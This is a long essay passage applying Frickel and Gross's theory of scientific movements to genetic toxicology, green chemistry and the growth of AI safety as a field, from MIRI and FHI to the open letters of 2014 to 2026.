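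The institutions survived the change of purpose. The Environmental Mutagen Society had about 1,000 members when Frickel wrote, and Allen describes genetic tests as a standard part of FDA drug approval and EPA pesticide evaluation. By the mid-1980s, Ames had changed his mind and was arguing that plants are full of natural mutagens and that small doses of synthetic ones were probably harmless, which delighted the chemical industry.

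## Green chemistry in the United States and France

Green chemistry is the design of chemical products and reactions to use and create as little hazardous material as possible. It began in the United States in the early 1990s and became established in France around 2007. Green chemists wanted their colleagues to stop inventing harmful chemicals, whereas genetic toxicologists had wanted chemicals to be tested for hidden harm. Officials and research funders first promoted green chemistry, while distinguished geneticists founded genetic toxicology.

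The harm a chemical does depends on how toxic it is and how much of it reaches people or wildlife. Most regulation limits exposure, for example through filters, protective equipment or rules on waste. Green chemists try to reduce the toxicity itself, since exposure controls can fail. Roberts (2005) writes in his doctoral dissertation, *Creating Green Chemistry*, that green chemists usually tell the story of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as an argument for inherently safer chemicals. He objects that this reduces the disaster to a technical failure.

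Paul Anastas, a chemist at the EPA, and John Warner set out twelve principles in their 1998 book *Green Chemistry: Theory and Practice*. Three of these are to use harmless solvents or none, to use raw materials from renewable sources such as plants, and to favour catalysts, which speed up a reaction without being consumed. The most demanding principle is to design molecules that do their job with as little toxicity as possible, which requires knowing what makes a molecule poisonous. Maxim (2017) explains in *Chemists’ Responsibility for the Health Impacts of Chemicals* that chemists had traditionally cared about what a substance could do and what it cost to make. They judged a reaction largely by its yield, the amount of product as a share of the theoretical maximum. Anastas objected that yield ignores the cost of controlling pollution and treating waste.

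Maxim's 2018 study is the fullest test of Frickel and Gross's theory on green chemistry. She used documents for the early history and interviewed 34 American and 36 French researchers, nearly all of them academics, between June 2013 and June 2014. She found them through literature and web searches, a list of projects with French public funding, and recommendations from other interviewees. All the interviewees said they worked in green chemistry. Maxim acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. It favours people with some stake in the label, which makes their admission that the label had made little difference more credible.

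### An agency's idea

By the late 1980s the EPA faced repeated controversies over toxic chemicals and criticism that its orders to industry did not control these chemicals. It began putting money and staff into preventing pollution at the source, an approach Congress endorsed in the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. Anastas joined the agency straight after his doctorate. Kenneth Hancock, who directed the chemistry division of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic chemistry, also supported the idea. He said in 1993 that every environmental problem humans had made came from chemistry, and that any solution would too.

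Maxim thinks this history fits the grievance proposition, because the founders wanted a revolution in what chemists took responsibility for and people like Hancock lent them legitimacy. Roberts applied the same four propositions and concluded that the grievance proposition "clearly stands neglected". The programme came out of a government agency, most of those involved were young, and none of the leaders worked at an especially prominent institution.

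Roberts has the stronger argument. Hancock's post made him an insider, but he committed money in 1992, after the EPA had changed its approach and Congress had legislated. His remark was also as much an invitation as a complaint. Anastas had the agency's political backing, charisma and a great capacity for work, and Maxim herself accepts that his age and academic rank were not his main assets. Maastricht University's *Green chemistry didn't just happen*, a summary of Arjan Linthorst's historical research, likewise credits EPA researchers in particular with driving the field's formation in the United States.

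Howard-Grenville, Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *If Chemists Don't Do It, Who's Going To?*, treat green chemistry as a change that chemists started among themselves, without a direct trigger from outside. They argue that if wider social change had been the immediate cause, the movement should have appeared in the 1970s, along with the first big environmental laws. This is a good argument against general environmental concern as the cause, but it is much weaker against a specific policy change in 1990 followed by an offer of research money. Still, nobody could order academic chemists to adopt the principles, so persuasion among peers mattered once the movement was under way.

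In France, well-established scientists led from the beginning. The national agricultural research institute, INRA, invested in green chemistry in the early 2000s. It had many specialists in crops, so it redefined the term to mean making chemicals from plants. A 2005 book coordinated by an INRA department head examined how best to use renewable carbon and did not mention the twelve principles. In 2006 Isabelle Rico-Lattes, a prize-winning chemist at the national research centre, CNRS, created a network that did build on the principles and came to include about 900 researchers.

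French chemists were unhappy mainly about the public image of their science. Maxim quotes Gérard Férey, who won the CNRS gold medal in 2010, urging his colleagues to campaign until the public gave chemistry its proper place. Others, including Rico-Lattes, thought research itself should adapt to what society wanted. So France had the eminent people that the grievance proposition requires, but many of them had few serious complaints about how chemists worked.

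### Money and recruits

In the United States, the NSF issued its first call for projects, worth $950,000, after Hancock's commitment in 1992. A joint call with the EPA followed in 1993. The Presidential Green Chemistry Challenge Awards began in 1995, and in 1997 the EPA, the University of North Carolina and several companies created the non-profit Green Chemistry Institute. The journal *Green Chemistry* started in 1999 with support from Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry.

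Dedicated research funding did not keep pace with these institutions. Congress rejected a bill to fund green chemistry three times. It then passed an amendment to fund projects through the NSF, and this became law in January 2011. Some of Maxim's American interviewees complained that the NSF had no clear criteria for what was green, and one said that it "hadn't really shifted the money". In France, the National Research Agency (ANR) ran programmes in sustainable chemistry from 2007 to 2013 whose funding reached about 9 million euros a year. These programmes were the main source of national funding for French chemists.

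The interviews show how differently the movement worked in the two countries.

| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Usual place of work | Often alone or in a small minority in the department | Teams of three to ten people, and in some cases dozens |
| Private money | Usually 0 to 30 percent of a researcher's funding | 5 to 50 percent of a team's operating budget, 28 percent on average |
| Ways into the field | Conferences and the 1998 book | Funding calls, publications, contacts in industry and conferences |
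| Effect of chemical regulation | Almost none on the choice of research | Known about, but left to companies |

The figures for private funding are not strictly comparable, because the French budgets exclude permanent salaries and include only direct industrial contracts. Even so, almost all the French researchers collaborated with industry, which the ANR strongly encouraged.

The French case supports the resources proposition, since the concept became established just as the funding programmes began. But counting adopters has limits, because when a country's main funder of chemistry asks for sustainable projects, chemists have a reason to describe their work that way whether or not they have changed their minds. One French interviewee said that after putting sound science into a project they could call it green or sustainable chemistry "in order to get funded". Roberts had worried in 2005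 that without its own funding green chemistry would end up serving other purposes. The French programmes provided that funding, but green chemistry still ended up serving other purposes in much the same way.

American recruitment looks more like what Frickel and Gross described. One researcher told Maxim of being "immediately converted" on meeting Anastas and Warner at a conference. The University of Oregon trained chemistry teachers from other universities every year. Apart from a few such as Oregon and Berkeley, departments did much less. One interviewee found green chemistry "difficult to sell" to colleagues. Genetic toxicologists had also managed without departments, but many of them had secure posts in federal laboratories.

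Roberts found that the Gordon Research Conferences on green chemistry, part of a prestigious series of scientific meetings, were consistently well attended, but that only a handful of people kept coming back. At the 2004 meeting, he heard participants complain that the research was ordinary, and he saw little agreement about what the field included. Most recruits did not stay, even though the organisers had the access that the recruitment proposition calls for.

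### Old work under a new name

Maxim's central finding is that after adopting the green chemistry label, most chemists in both countries worked on subjects that predated it, such as catalysis, alternative solvents and materials made from plants. One American described the twelve principles as "more like a cover for what, in the 1990s, were existing things". Another American's group had been using supercritical fluids for their environmental benefits before anyone spoke of green chemistry. These fluids, which are hot and compressed enough to behave partly like a gas and partly like a liquid, can replace toxic solvents.

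Some chemists did change direction, and they mostly described choosing a new topic, such as polymers or energy storage. Interviewees rarely mentioned the deliberate design of harmless molecules, which was the founders' most original proposal and the only new field that came up.

The meaning of "green" varied with the speaker and the audience. A substance could be called green because it came from corn or orange peel, because it replaced something worse, or because it broke down after use. One chemist's definition put better performance and lower cost first, then added an environmental benefit. These definitions could conflict. Ionic liquids, which are salts that are liquid at low temperatures, counted as green because they could replace toxic solvents, although some are toxic themselves.

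The interviewees found toxicity the hardest thing to include. Most of the Americans said they ignored toxicology and had no training in it, and the French overwhelmingly thought it was somebody else's job. One French researcher who made nanoparticles admitted that the team did not think much about the particles' toxicity. The founders had wanted all chemists to learn some toxicology, but twenty years later American universities barely taught it to them. Maxim quotes the director of the Green Chemistry Institute, who described major research universities as "ferociously antagonistic" to the idea.

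The chemists defended this by arguing that exposure is the main cause of risk and that they cannot control how other people use their discoveries. One compared the demand to expecting nuclear physicists to think about bombs every time they think. A French chemist asked whether paracetamol in waste water was the fault of the inventor, the manufacturer or the patients who took too much of it. These are fair points about blame, but they are less convincing as reasons for knowing nothing about toxicity, because the founders proposed that chemists use their influence at the one stage where they have it, when they choose a molecule.

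Maxim concludes that three of the four propositions fit green chemistry well and that the framing proposition shows what is unusual about it. Except for a committed minority, green chemists had no intellectual identity distinct from that of other chemists. They shared a term and a list of principles, and used both mainly to manage their funding, teaching and reputations.

### Different reasons for different chemists

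Howard-Grenville and colleagues show that the founders and their allies had encouraged much of this variety. They interviewed 38 chemists between 2009 and 2015, some more than once, and analysed 84 editorials and commentaries. In the last round of interviews, they sought out sceptics and people who avoided the label. They found that advocates kept the principles concrete and offered three kinds of reason for using them.

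One argument for green chemistry was that it was ordinary good chemistry with plenty left to discover, which appealed to chemists as innovators. The moral argument, that chemists ought to reduce the harm they cause, worked best on them as teachers or spokespeople who had to face students and the public. The practical argument appealed to anyone with a problem to solve. One chemist adopted greener experiments because they needed less safety equipment, which let more students fit into the teaching laboratory and made his teaching load manageable. Advocates chose among these arguments deliberately. One spent two minutes telling audiences of academic chemists how bad things were and then 58 minutes on brilliant science. Another chemist called the general strategy "intellectual flypaper".

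People's different reasons for supporting green chemistry conflicted. Practical successes at small teaching colleges made the subject look second-rate to elite researchers. Others complained that colleagues were putting a "green wrapper" around unrelated work, or publishing yet another reaction run in carbon dioxide. Manufacturers welcomed help with reducing waste, but a company that made PVC did not want to hear that PVC itself was the problem. The moral case also offended some highly skilled chemists, who knew how difficult the task was and disliked being told they were irresponsible. Some advocates responded by asking for stricter measurement, especially of a product's effects from raw material to disposal. Others thought that variety kept the movement alive and warned against settling on one standard.

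Green chemistry grew quickly. Howard-Grenville and colleagues report nearly 4,800 academic papers and 12,400 patented inventions within ten years of the principles. But these totals are a poor guide to how much chemists changed their work. Their database of 6,394 papers includes any paper that applied at least one principle, whether or not it used the label "green chemistry", and research on catalysis already satisfies one principle. They also cite the 2005 Nobel Prize in Chemistry as a prize for green chemistry, but the laureates had developed catalysts for rearranging carbon bonds and had done much of that work before the term existed.

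### Spread and purpose

Two assessments from 2005 seem to contradict each other. Woodhouse and Breyman (2005) asked whether scientists and engineers doing their ordinary jobs could count as participants in a social movement. They thought green chemists could, and described them as a small minority who were gradually building institutions and winning converts. Roberts judged that the movement "simply is not working". He complained that few people were willing to change how they practised chemistry, though he did not deny that a great deal of research was being published under the movement's name. He thought the largest obstacle was the way advocates framed the movement.

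Part of Roberts's evidence was political. In the 1990s some scientists and policymakers proposed phasing out chlorine in the chemical industry, and the leaders of green chemistry declined to support them. At a 2005 conference, Anastas defended this as a strategic choice, since the movement dealt with properties such as toxicity, not whole classes of chemicals. Roberts thought it showed a lack of will to oppose any part of the industry. He also cited a 2003 RAND report on 25 cases, which found real benefits but described the development of green chemistry as still in its infancy.

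Roberts wrote before the French programmes began and before much of the growth in publications, and he wanted a broader political coalition than the founders had promised. The movement has since spread more than he expected. Maxim, writing more than ten years later and drawing on far more interviews, disagreed with some of his reasoning but reached similar conclusions about whether chemists had changed their practice. The two assessments from 2005 are compatible if Woodhouse and Breyman were right about the converts and Roberts was right about what conversion involved.

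Several people told Roberts that the movement would have failed if chemists were still discussing green chemistry in twenty years, because by then all chemistry should be green. By this standard, which the founders had set themselves, a lasting journal and institute could be signs that the work remained a speciality, although Frickel and Gross would count them as success.

Broad framing probably helped green chemistry spread. Some French chemists knew the term in the mid-1990s but avoided it because it sounded ideological, and moral appeals put off some Americans too. A movement that required every member to study toxicology would almost certainly have been smaller. Greve, in *Fertilizing green chemistry*, points out that inconsistency among the principles did not make the movement fail, since chemists who had accepted them could then work on reconciling them. The looser version also brought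 some improvements, such as less waste and safer student laboratories. None of these studies measures whether it reduced the total harm from chemicals.

It is harder to show that broad framing made the movement lose its aim. Advocates said that following one or two of the principles might be enough, which made them easy to adopt, and chemists who can choose among them will usually leave out the one that requires a second discipline. But chemists had never learned toxicology, and universities had little reason to start teaching it. INRA had left the aim out of its definition of green chemistry from the start. The framing seems to have made toxicity easy to neglect, but chemists' reasons for neglecting it came mostly from their training and funding. In genetic toxicology, cancer research replaced the original aim but used the same tests, whereas green chemists could drop their aim and keep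 working much as before.

Relabelling, which also makes AI safety research harder to count, can sometimes be more than a change of name. A chemist who adopts a term to get a grant may later take its meaning seriously, and Maxim thinks that the flexibility of green chemistry could still help it to change chemistry as a whole. Green chemistry could equally lose its environmental purpose if funders and governments turned to other priorities. By the time she wrote, some American green chemists, including Anastas, were urging their colleagues to return to designing harmless molecules, but she found no similar effort in France.

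## AI safety's founders outside academic computer science, 2000 to 2014

The leading figures in AI safety's first two organisations, founded in 2000 and 2005, were outsiders to computer science. The field began without the distinguished scientists that genetic toxicology had at its start, or the government officials that green chemistry had. The grievance proposition fits AI safety's first fourteen years worse than any other part of its history.

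### Early warnings

Eminent people had worried about intelligent machines long before 2000. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, suggested in a 1951 lecture that machines would eventually outstrip human thought and take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in a 1960 essay that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" closer. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes this essay and traces today's concern with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) back to early cybernetics. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones. He called this an intelligence explosion and thought people would benefit only if they could keep the first such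 machine under control.

None of the three went on to found a society, a journal or a research programme on controlling intelligent machines. Such a programme would probably have had little to do, since there was no capable machine to study. Geneticists who worried about chemicals could test them on fruit flies and bacteria, and they still took almost two decades to organise. Artificial intelligence was also hardly a field in 1951, and Turing's remark was more a prediction than the kind of complaint Frickel and Gross had in mind, which was a grievance against a field's central tendencies.

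The grievance test also requires a link between the early complaint and the later organisation. The founders of AI safety built on Good's argument. But Turing died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964, and Good, who lived until 2009, founded neither organisation. In genetic toxicology, by contrast, Hollaender both raised the alarm and organised the society. The early worriers gave AI safety an argument and some respectable names to cite, which helps with framing, but they could not provide jobs, introductions or protection.

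### The Singularity Institute

The first organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its founding to 27 July 2000 and names Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the founders. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also supports the 2000 date, since it lists a tax filing for every year from 2000 to 2022. It dates the change of name to February 2013. MIRI counts 4,488 donors since its founding. The earliest outside accountant's review it lists covers 2012, probably because MIRI was too small to need one before then.

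Yudkowsky, the institute's main thinker, was twenty and had no degree or academic post. He published his ideas himself and circulated them on mailing lists. Most readers of these lists were transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to extend their lives and abilities. Some called themselves singularitarians because they looked forward to the singularity, when machines smarter than humans would transform the world.

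Two of Eliezer Yudkowsky's texts from 2000 are titled "The Singularitarian Principles" and "Coding a Transhuman AI". The second title suggests that he was at least as interested in building such a machine as in restraining one. MIRI's stated purpose is now to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later funded it, describes its work as computer science and mathematics research meant to reduce the risks. The institute therefore seems to have started as an attempt to bring superintelligence about, and its complaint about how others were pursuing that goal probably came later. If so, the organisation existed before the grievance and before any eminent insider took it up.

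Yudkowsky's position nevertheless fits part of Frickel and Gross's reasoning. He could dissent with as little risk as a tenured geneticist, because he had no academic reputation to lose and was not looking for a university job. His disadvantage was that he had no students to train, no grants to award and no vote on whom a department hired.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an informal history by a longtime member, is the fullest record. Sandberg warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. He names two early allies, neither of which did AI research. One was James Martin, a donor who thought the century would make or break humanity, and the other was the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared offices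 with FHI. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it funded FHI.

The early institute had a director and three salaried researchers. Martin's school at Oxford gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or about £200,000 a year, and then £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. The main funding Sandberg lists, which also includes money from an insurance company and private donors, adds up to a little over £4 million by 2016.

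FHI's funding limited what it could study. Its first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, concerned the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Researchers felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in money. People from outside the institute also sat on its appointment panels. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers and five books, a respectable output for an academic department. In return for Oxford's reputation and salaries, FHI had to spend part of its time working like an ordinary research group. Frickel and Gross had this kind of arrangement in mind when they weighed a movement's resources against its autonomy.

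In its early years FHI was a philosophy institute with an interest in AI, which became its main subject only gradually. In the late 1990s Bostrom had published an estimate of when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI, and Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where AI was one of several topics. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, which he published in 2014. FHI held its first conference explicitly on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The Singularity Institute had been working on the subject for a decade before FHI hired anyone to do so full-time.

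### The transhumanist genealogy

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a different account of where the founders' ideas came from. They argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they think safety procedures are possible.

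The acronym TESCREAL covers transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning, and longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and treats the next three as variations on it.

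The movement's history supports the transhumanist part of this account. Yudkowsky posted to the Extropians' mailing list and called himself a singularitarian, and FHI began with work on human enhancement. *the misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, repeats a story that he won Martin over at a dinner by talking about existential risk and transhumanism.

The step from transhumanism to eugenics is harder to establish. Transhumanists mostly talk about improvements that people would choose for themselves, whereas the historical eugenicists wanted to control who had children. A shared interest in intelligence is some evidence of descent, but it does not show that transhumanists inherited the eugenicists' prejudices. A disreputable origin also would not settle whether the danger from AI is real. Frickel found sympathy for a reformed eugenics among the founders of genetic toxicology too, and they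 were right that the chemicals they worried about damaged genes.

Critics have also questioned the acronym itself. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a defence of the term, begins with an imaginary partygoer in Silicon Valley who expects an intelligence explosion, then a utopia, then the colonisation of the universe. An invented character is not evidence of how many members of the movement hold all these beliefs, or of whether their work depends on them, although such people do exist.

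Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, adopts the genealogy and looks for its effects in 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Language models classified each paper from its title and abstract. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, partly because of how the categories were defined. Each paper could belong to only one category, and research on discrimination counted as AI ethics, so a paper mainly about racial harm would usually have been left out of the safety category. The count shows how separate the two literatures are, but it cannot show that eugenics caused the separation.

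AI safety's transhumanist origins matter to its sociology even if we set eugenics aside, because transhumanist circles gave it readers, beliefs and friendships before any prominent computer scientist had complained about the direction of the field. Frickel and Gross expected movements with ties to a wider social movement to have older leaders, but AI safety had such ties from the beginning and its first leader was twenty.

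Gebru and Torres also treat the people who wanted to build AGI and the people who feared it as a single movement. They have a point about the early years. Demis Hassabis, whose new company DeepMind aimed to build general AI, spoke at FHI's 2011 conference. FHI's next conference, in December 2012, ran alongside the annual AGI conference. Most mainstream machine learning researchers thought AGI was too remote to plan for, so its would-be builders and critics were among the few people who took each other's subject seriously.

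### What becomes of the grievance proposition

By the test set out earlier, this history counts against the proposition. Outsiders organised the movement, and most of the well-known computer scientists who endorsed it did so after 2014. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote address at a conference on the philosophy of AI that FHI hosted in September 2013, but that was thirteen years after the Singularity Institute was founded.

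A single exception does not refute a claim about likelihood, and it is less of a problem for Little's reading, which makes only the grievance necessary. But even that reading is somewhat hard to reconcile with an institute that seems to have organised before it found its grievance.

Another possibility is that anyone can start a movement but only insiders can make it succeed within a discipline. Frickel's account of Hollaender suggests this, and so does FHI's experience. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI's researchers began publishing regularly at AI conferences partly in response. However, this changes a claim about how movements emerge into one about whether they succeed. It is better to treat it as a separate hypothesis, that a movement founded by outsiders will stall until insiders join, and to test it against what happened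 after 2014.

Counting Bostrom as an insider of philosophy, and people like Hassabis as insiders of AGI research, would also save the proposition, but it would then exclude almost nothing, because almost every movement has had a founder with high standing in some field. The two cases also fit imperfectly. Bostrom matches Frickel and Gross's allowance for well-connected younger scholars quite well, but by Sandberg's account FHI started without prestige, a track record or a clear disciplinary home, so he was hardly an eminent philosopher leading a revolt. AGI research was itself marginal. Bostrom's Oxford post did matter, but as a source of resources, namely offices, colleagues and credibility.

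The simplest conclusion seems the right one, that the grievance proposition fails for the emergence of AI safety.

### How outsiders get in

Research on other fields suggests why outsiders sometimes get further than Frickel and Gross would expect. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens to a subfield of biomedicine when one of its stars dies. They started with a pool of 12,935 elite life scientists and took 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. An algorithm grouped articles into subfields by their keywords, titles and abstracts, so the boundaries did not depend on who cited or worked with whom. They then compared changes in the dead scientists' subfields with changes in matched subfields whose stars had lived.

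After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6 percent on average. Much of the new work came from people who had been active in other fields, and it was unusually likely to become highly cited. The prospect of challenging a star had apparently been enough to deter these people, and the stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. In some subfields, though, the star's surviving collaborators may have continued to restrict entry.

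These results complicate the role of eminence in the theory. Eminent scientists are secure enough to dissent, but the presence of those who are content with their field may discourage others from dissenting. The comparison with AI safety is limited because the outsiders in the study were working scientists who moved between subfields, and an 8.6 percent increase in articles is much smaller than a new movement. Azoulay and colleagues also advise against applying their findings to sciences organised differently from biomedicine. Unlike the outsiders in the study, Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not enter after a star's death. They chose a topic on which hardly any star was working, so they had nobody in particular to defer to.

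Bioethics is a closer parallel. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, describes how authority over medical ethics passed from American doctors to theologians, philosophers and lawyers. Following the historian Robert Baker, he attributes this largely to the profession's neglect of the subject. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. When heart transplants and research scandals made the subject urgent, the people who had studied it were outsiders. By 1984, 84 percent of medical schools required a course. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent only $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

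Baker's comparison with Europe strengthens the argument. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional bodies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained secondary figures. Insiders' neglect therefore seems to create an opening for outsiders, which Frickel and Gross's propositions leave out. AI researchers who thought human-level AI was decades away left a similar opening. But American courts and government commissions soon needed experts on medical ethics, whereas before 2014 hardly any official needed an expert on superintelligence.

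Outsiders can also fail to gain acceptance from established scientists. Muehlhauser looked at cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, and at molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would assemble objects atom by atom. Advocates of both wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and spoke dismissively of scientists in neighboring fields. According to a cryonicist's account, which may be biased, specialists in low-temperature biology responded by changing their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this hostility mattered, since doubts about whether either technology could work might entirely explain why both fields grew slowly.

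In 2005 AI safety looked rather like these two fields. It had large claims, few technical results and a leading figure without credentials. Drexler joined FHI in 2011. Machine learning advanced much faster in the 2010s than most specialists had expected. This helped distinguish AI safety from the other two fields, though it was outside its members' control. Frickel and Gross's approach explains success by social causes whether or not a belief is true, but in this case the behaviour of the technology was probably part of what persuaded people.

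### Builders who knew the theory

Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as his employer, Open Philanthropy, saw it in mid-2016, and he expected to apply the lessons to that research. He already knew Frickel and Gross's theory, having interviewed Frickel in July 2014 as MIRI's director. In that interview, he asked who, apart from sociologists, might use such research to solve practical problems. Frickel replied that the "product" was still under development, and that its most obvious users were academics who wanted to change the direction of their own field. MIRI did not fit that description, because it was trying to change a field from outside.

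If an institute's director learns that eminent allies help a movement and then recruits some, the theory will seem to have predicted a result that it helped to cause. The dates limit this problem. The Singularity Institute was five years old when Frickel and Gross published their article, and FHI opened that same year, so the theory can't have guided either founding. AI safety is therefore a fair test of the grievance proposition, which is the one that does badly. Any later success of the propositions about resources, recruitment and framing deserves more suspicion.

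How much the study of earlier movements changed AI safety depends on what the field's builders would have done anyway. Muehlhauser concluded in 2017 that people had already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, and that these often worked. Field-builders could have thought of these methods without sociology. Sandberg similarly describes field-building at FHI as convincing practitioners, showing that progress is possible, setting research agendas and directing money to the topic. The lesson from cryonics and nanotechnology, that members of a young field should avoid insulting researchers in neighbouring fields, is less obvious and closer to movement theory's proposition about framing. If AI safety researchers later became more tactful towards machine learning researchers, one reason may be that a major funder had studied what happened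 to less tactful movements.

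## Eminent computer scientists join, 2014 to 2026

From 2014, some of the most honoured computer scientists took up AI safety's complaint, and by 2026 the chief scientists of several leading AI companies had done so too. If a movement founded by outsiders stalls until insiders join, AI safety should have grown faster once these scientists joined. The field did grow, but AI also advanced greatly in those twelve years, and it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from the new members and how much from the advances in AI.

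### Russell and the 2015 letter

In the spring of 2014 Stuart Russell wrote a newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Russell was the only insider in AI research among the four, though Hawking was far more famous. They warned against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes, among them MIRI and FHI, was doing serious research on the risks.

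In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded the year before, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Belfield (2020) calls it a landmark in *Activism by the AI Community*. The conference led to a research agenda and an open letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. Belfield was not a neutral observer, since he worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, but large numbers of AI researchers had never before publicly treated the subject as respectable.

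The letter's wording helps explain why so many signed. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, without mentioning extinction or asking anyone to slow down. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later disagreed sharply about the danger, all signed. A signature in 2015 is therefore weak evidence that the signatory shared the founders' fears.

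Besides signing, Russell in August 2016 opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, in one of the world's leading computer science departments. Unlike Yudkowsky, he could train doctoral students and influence hiring.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio's endorsement carried more weight than Russell's because they had helped invent the technology that now worried them.

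Bengio and Russell signed another Future of Life Institute letter in March 2023. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some supposed signatories denied any involvement. LeCun said publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with the premise.

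Hinton did not sign that letter either, but in May he left Google to speak freely about the risks. He said recent language models had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement described a far worse danger than the 2015 letter had, but it did not specify who should act.

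Later statements made more specific demands. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation if they spoke about serious risks. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800 signatories on the day of release, and the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000. Most worked outside machine learning, including religious leaders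 and politicians, so the total is a better measure of public support than of opinion within the field.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked only that the United States government support an international effort to develop such tools.

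The letter had more than 1,200 signatories by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* names the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI as supporters of the initiative.

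The signatories wanted the option of slowing down rather than a slowdown itself. The Decoder pointed out that they did not agree among themselves, and their comments on the letter confirm this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to Thinking Machines, valued the letter for establishing common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and wanted companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves. Meta's chief scientist wrote more generally about responsibility and thoughtfulness.

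The list of signatories that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied on the first day has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, so nearly a quarter were anonymous. Frickel and Gross would expect this, since dissent is less risky for a chief scientist than for a junior engineer. However, the list does not include the anonymous signatories' ranks, so they may not have been junior.

The phrase spread quickly. In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to work together to "pace the frontier" in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). A few days later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term.

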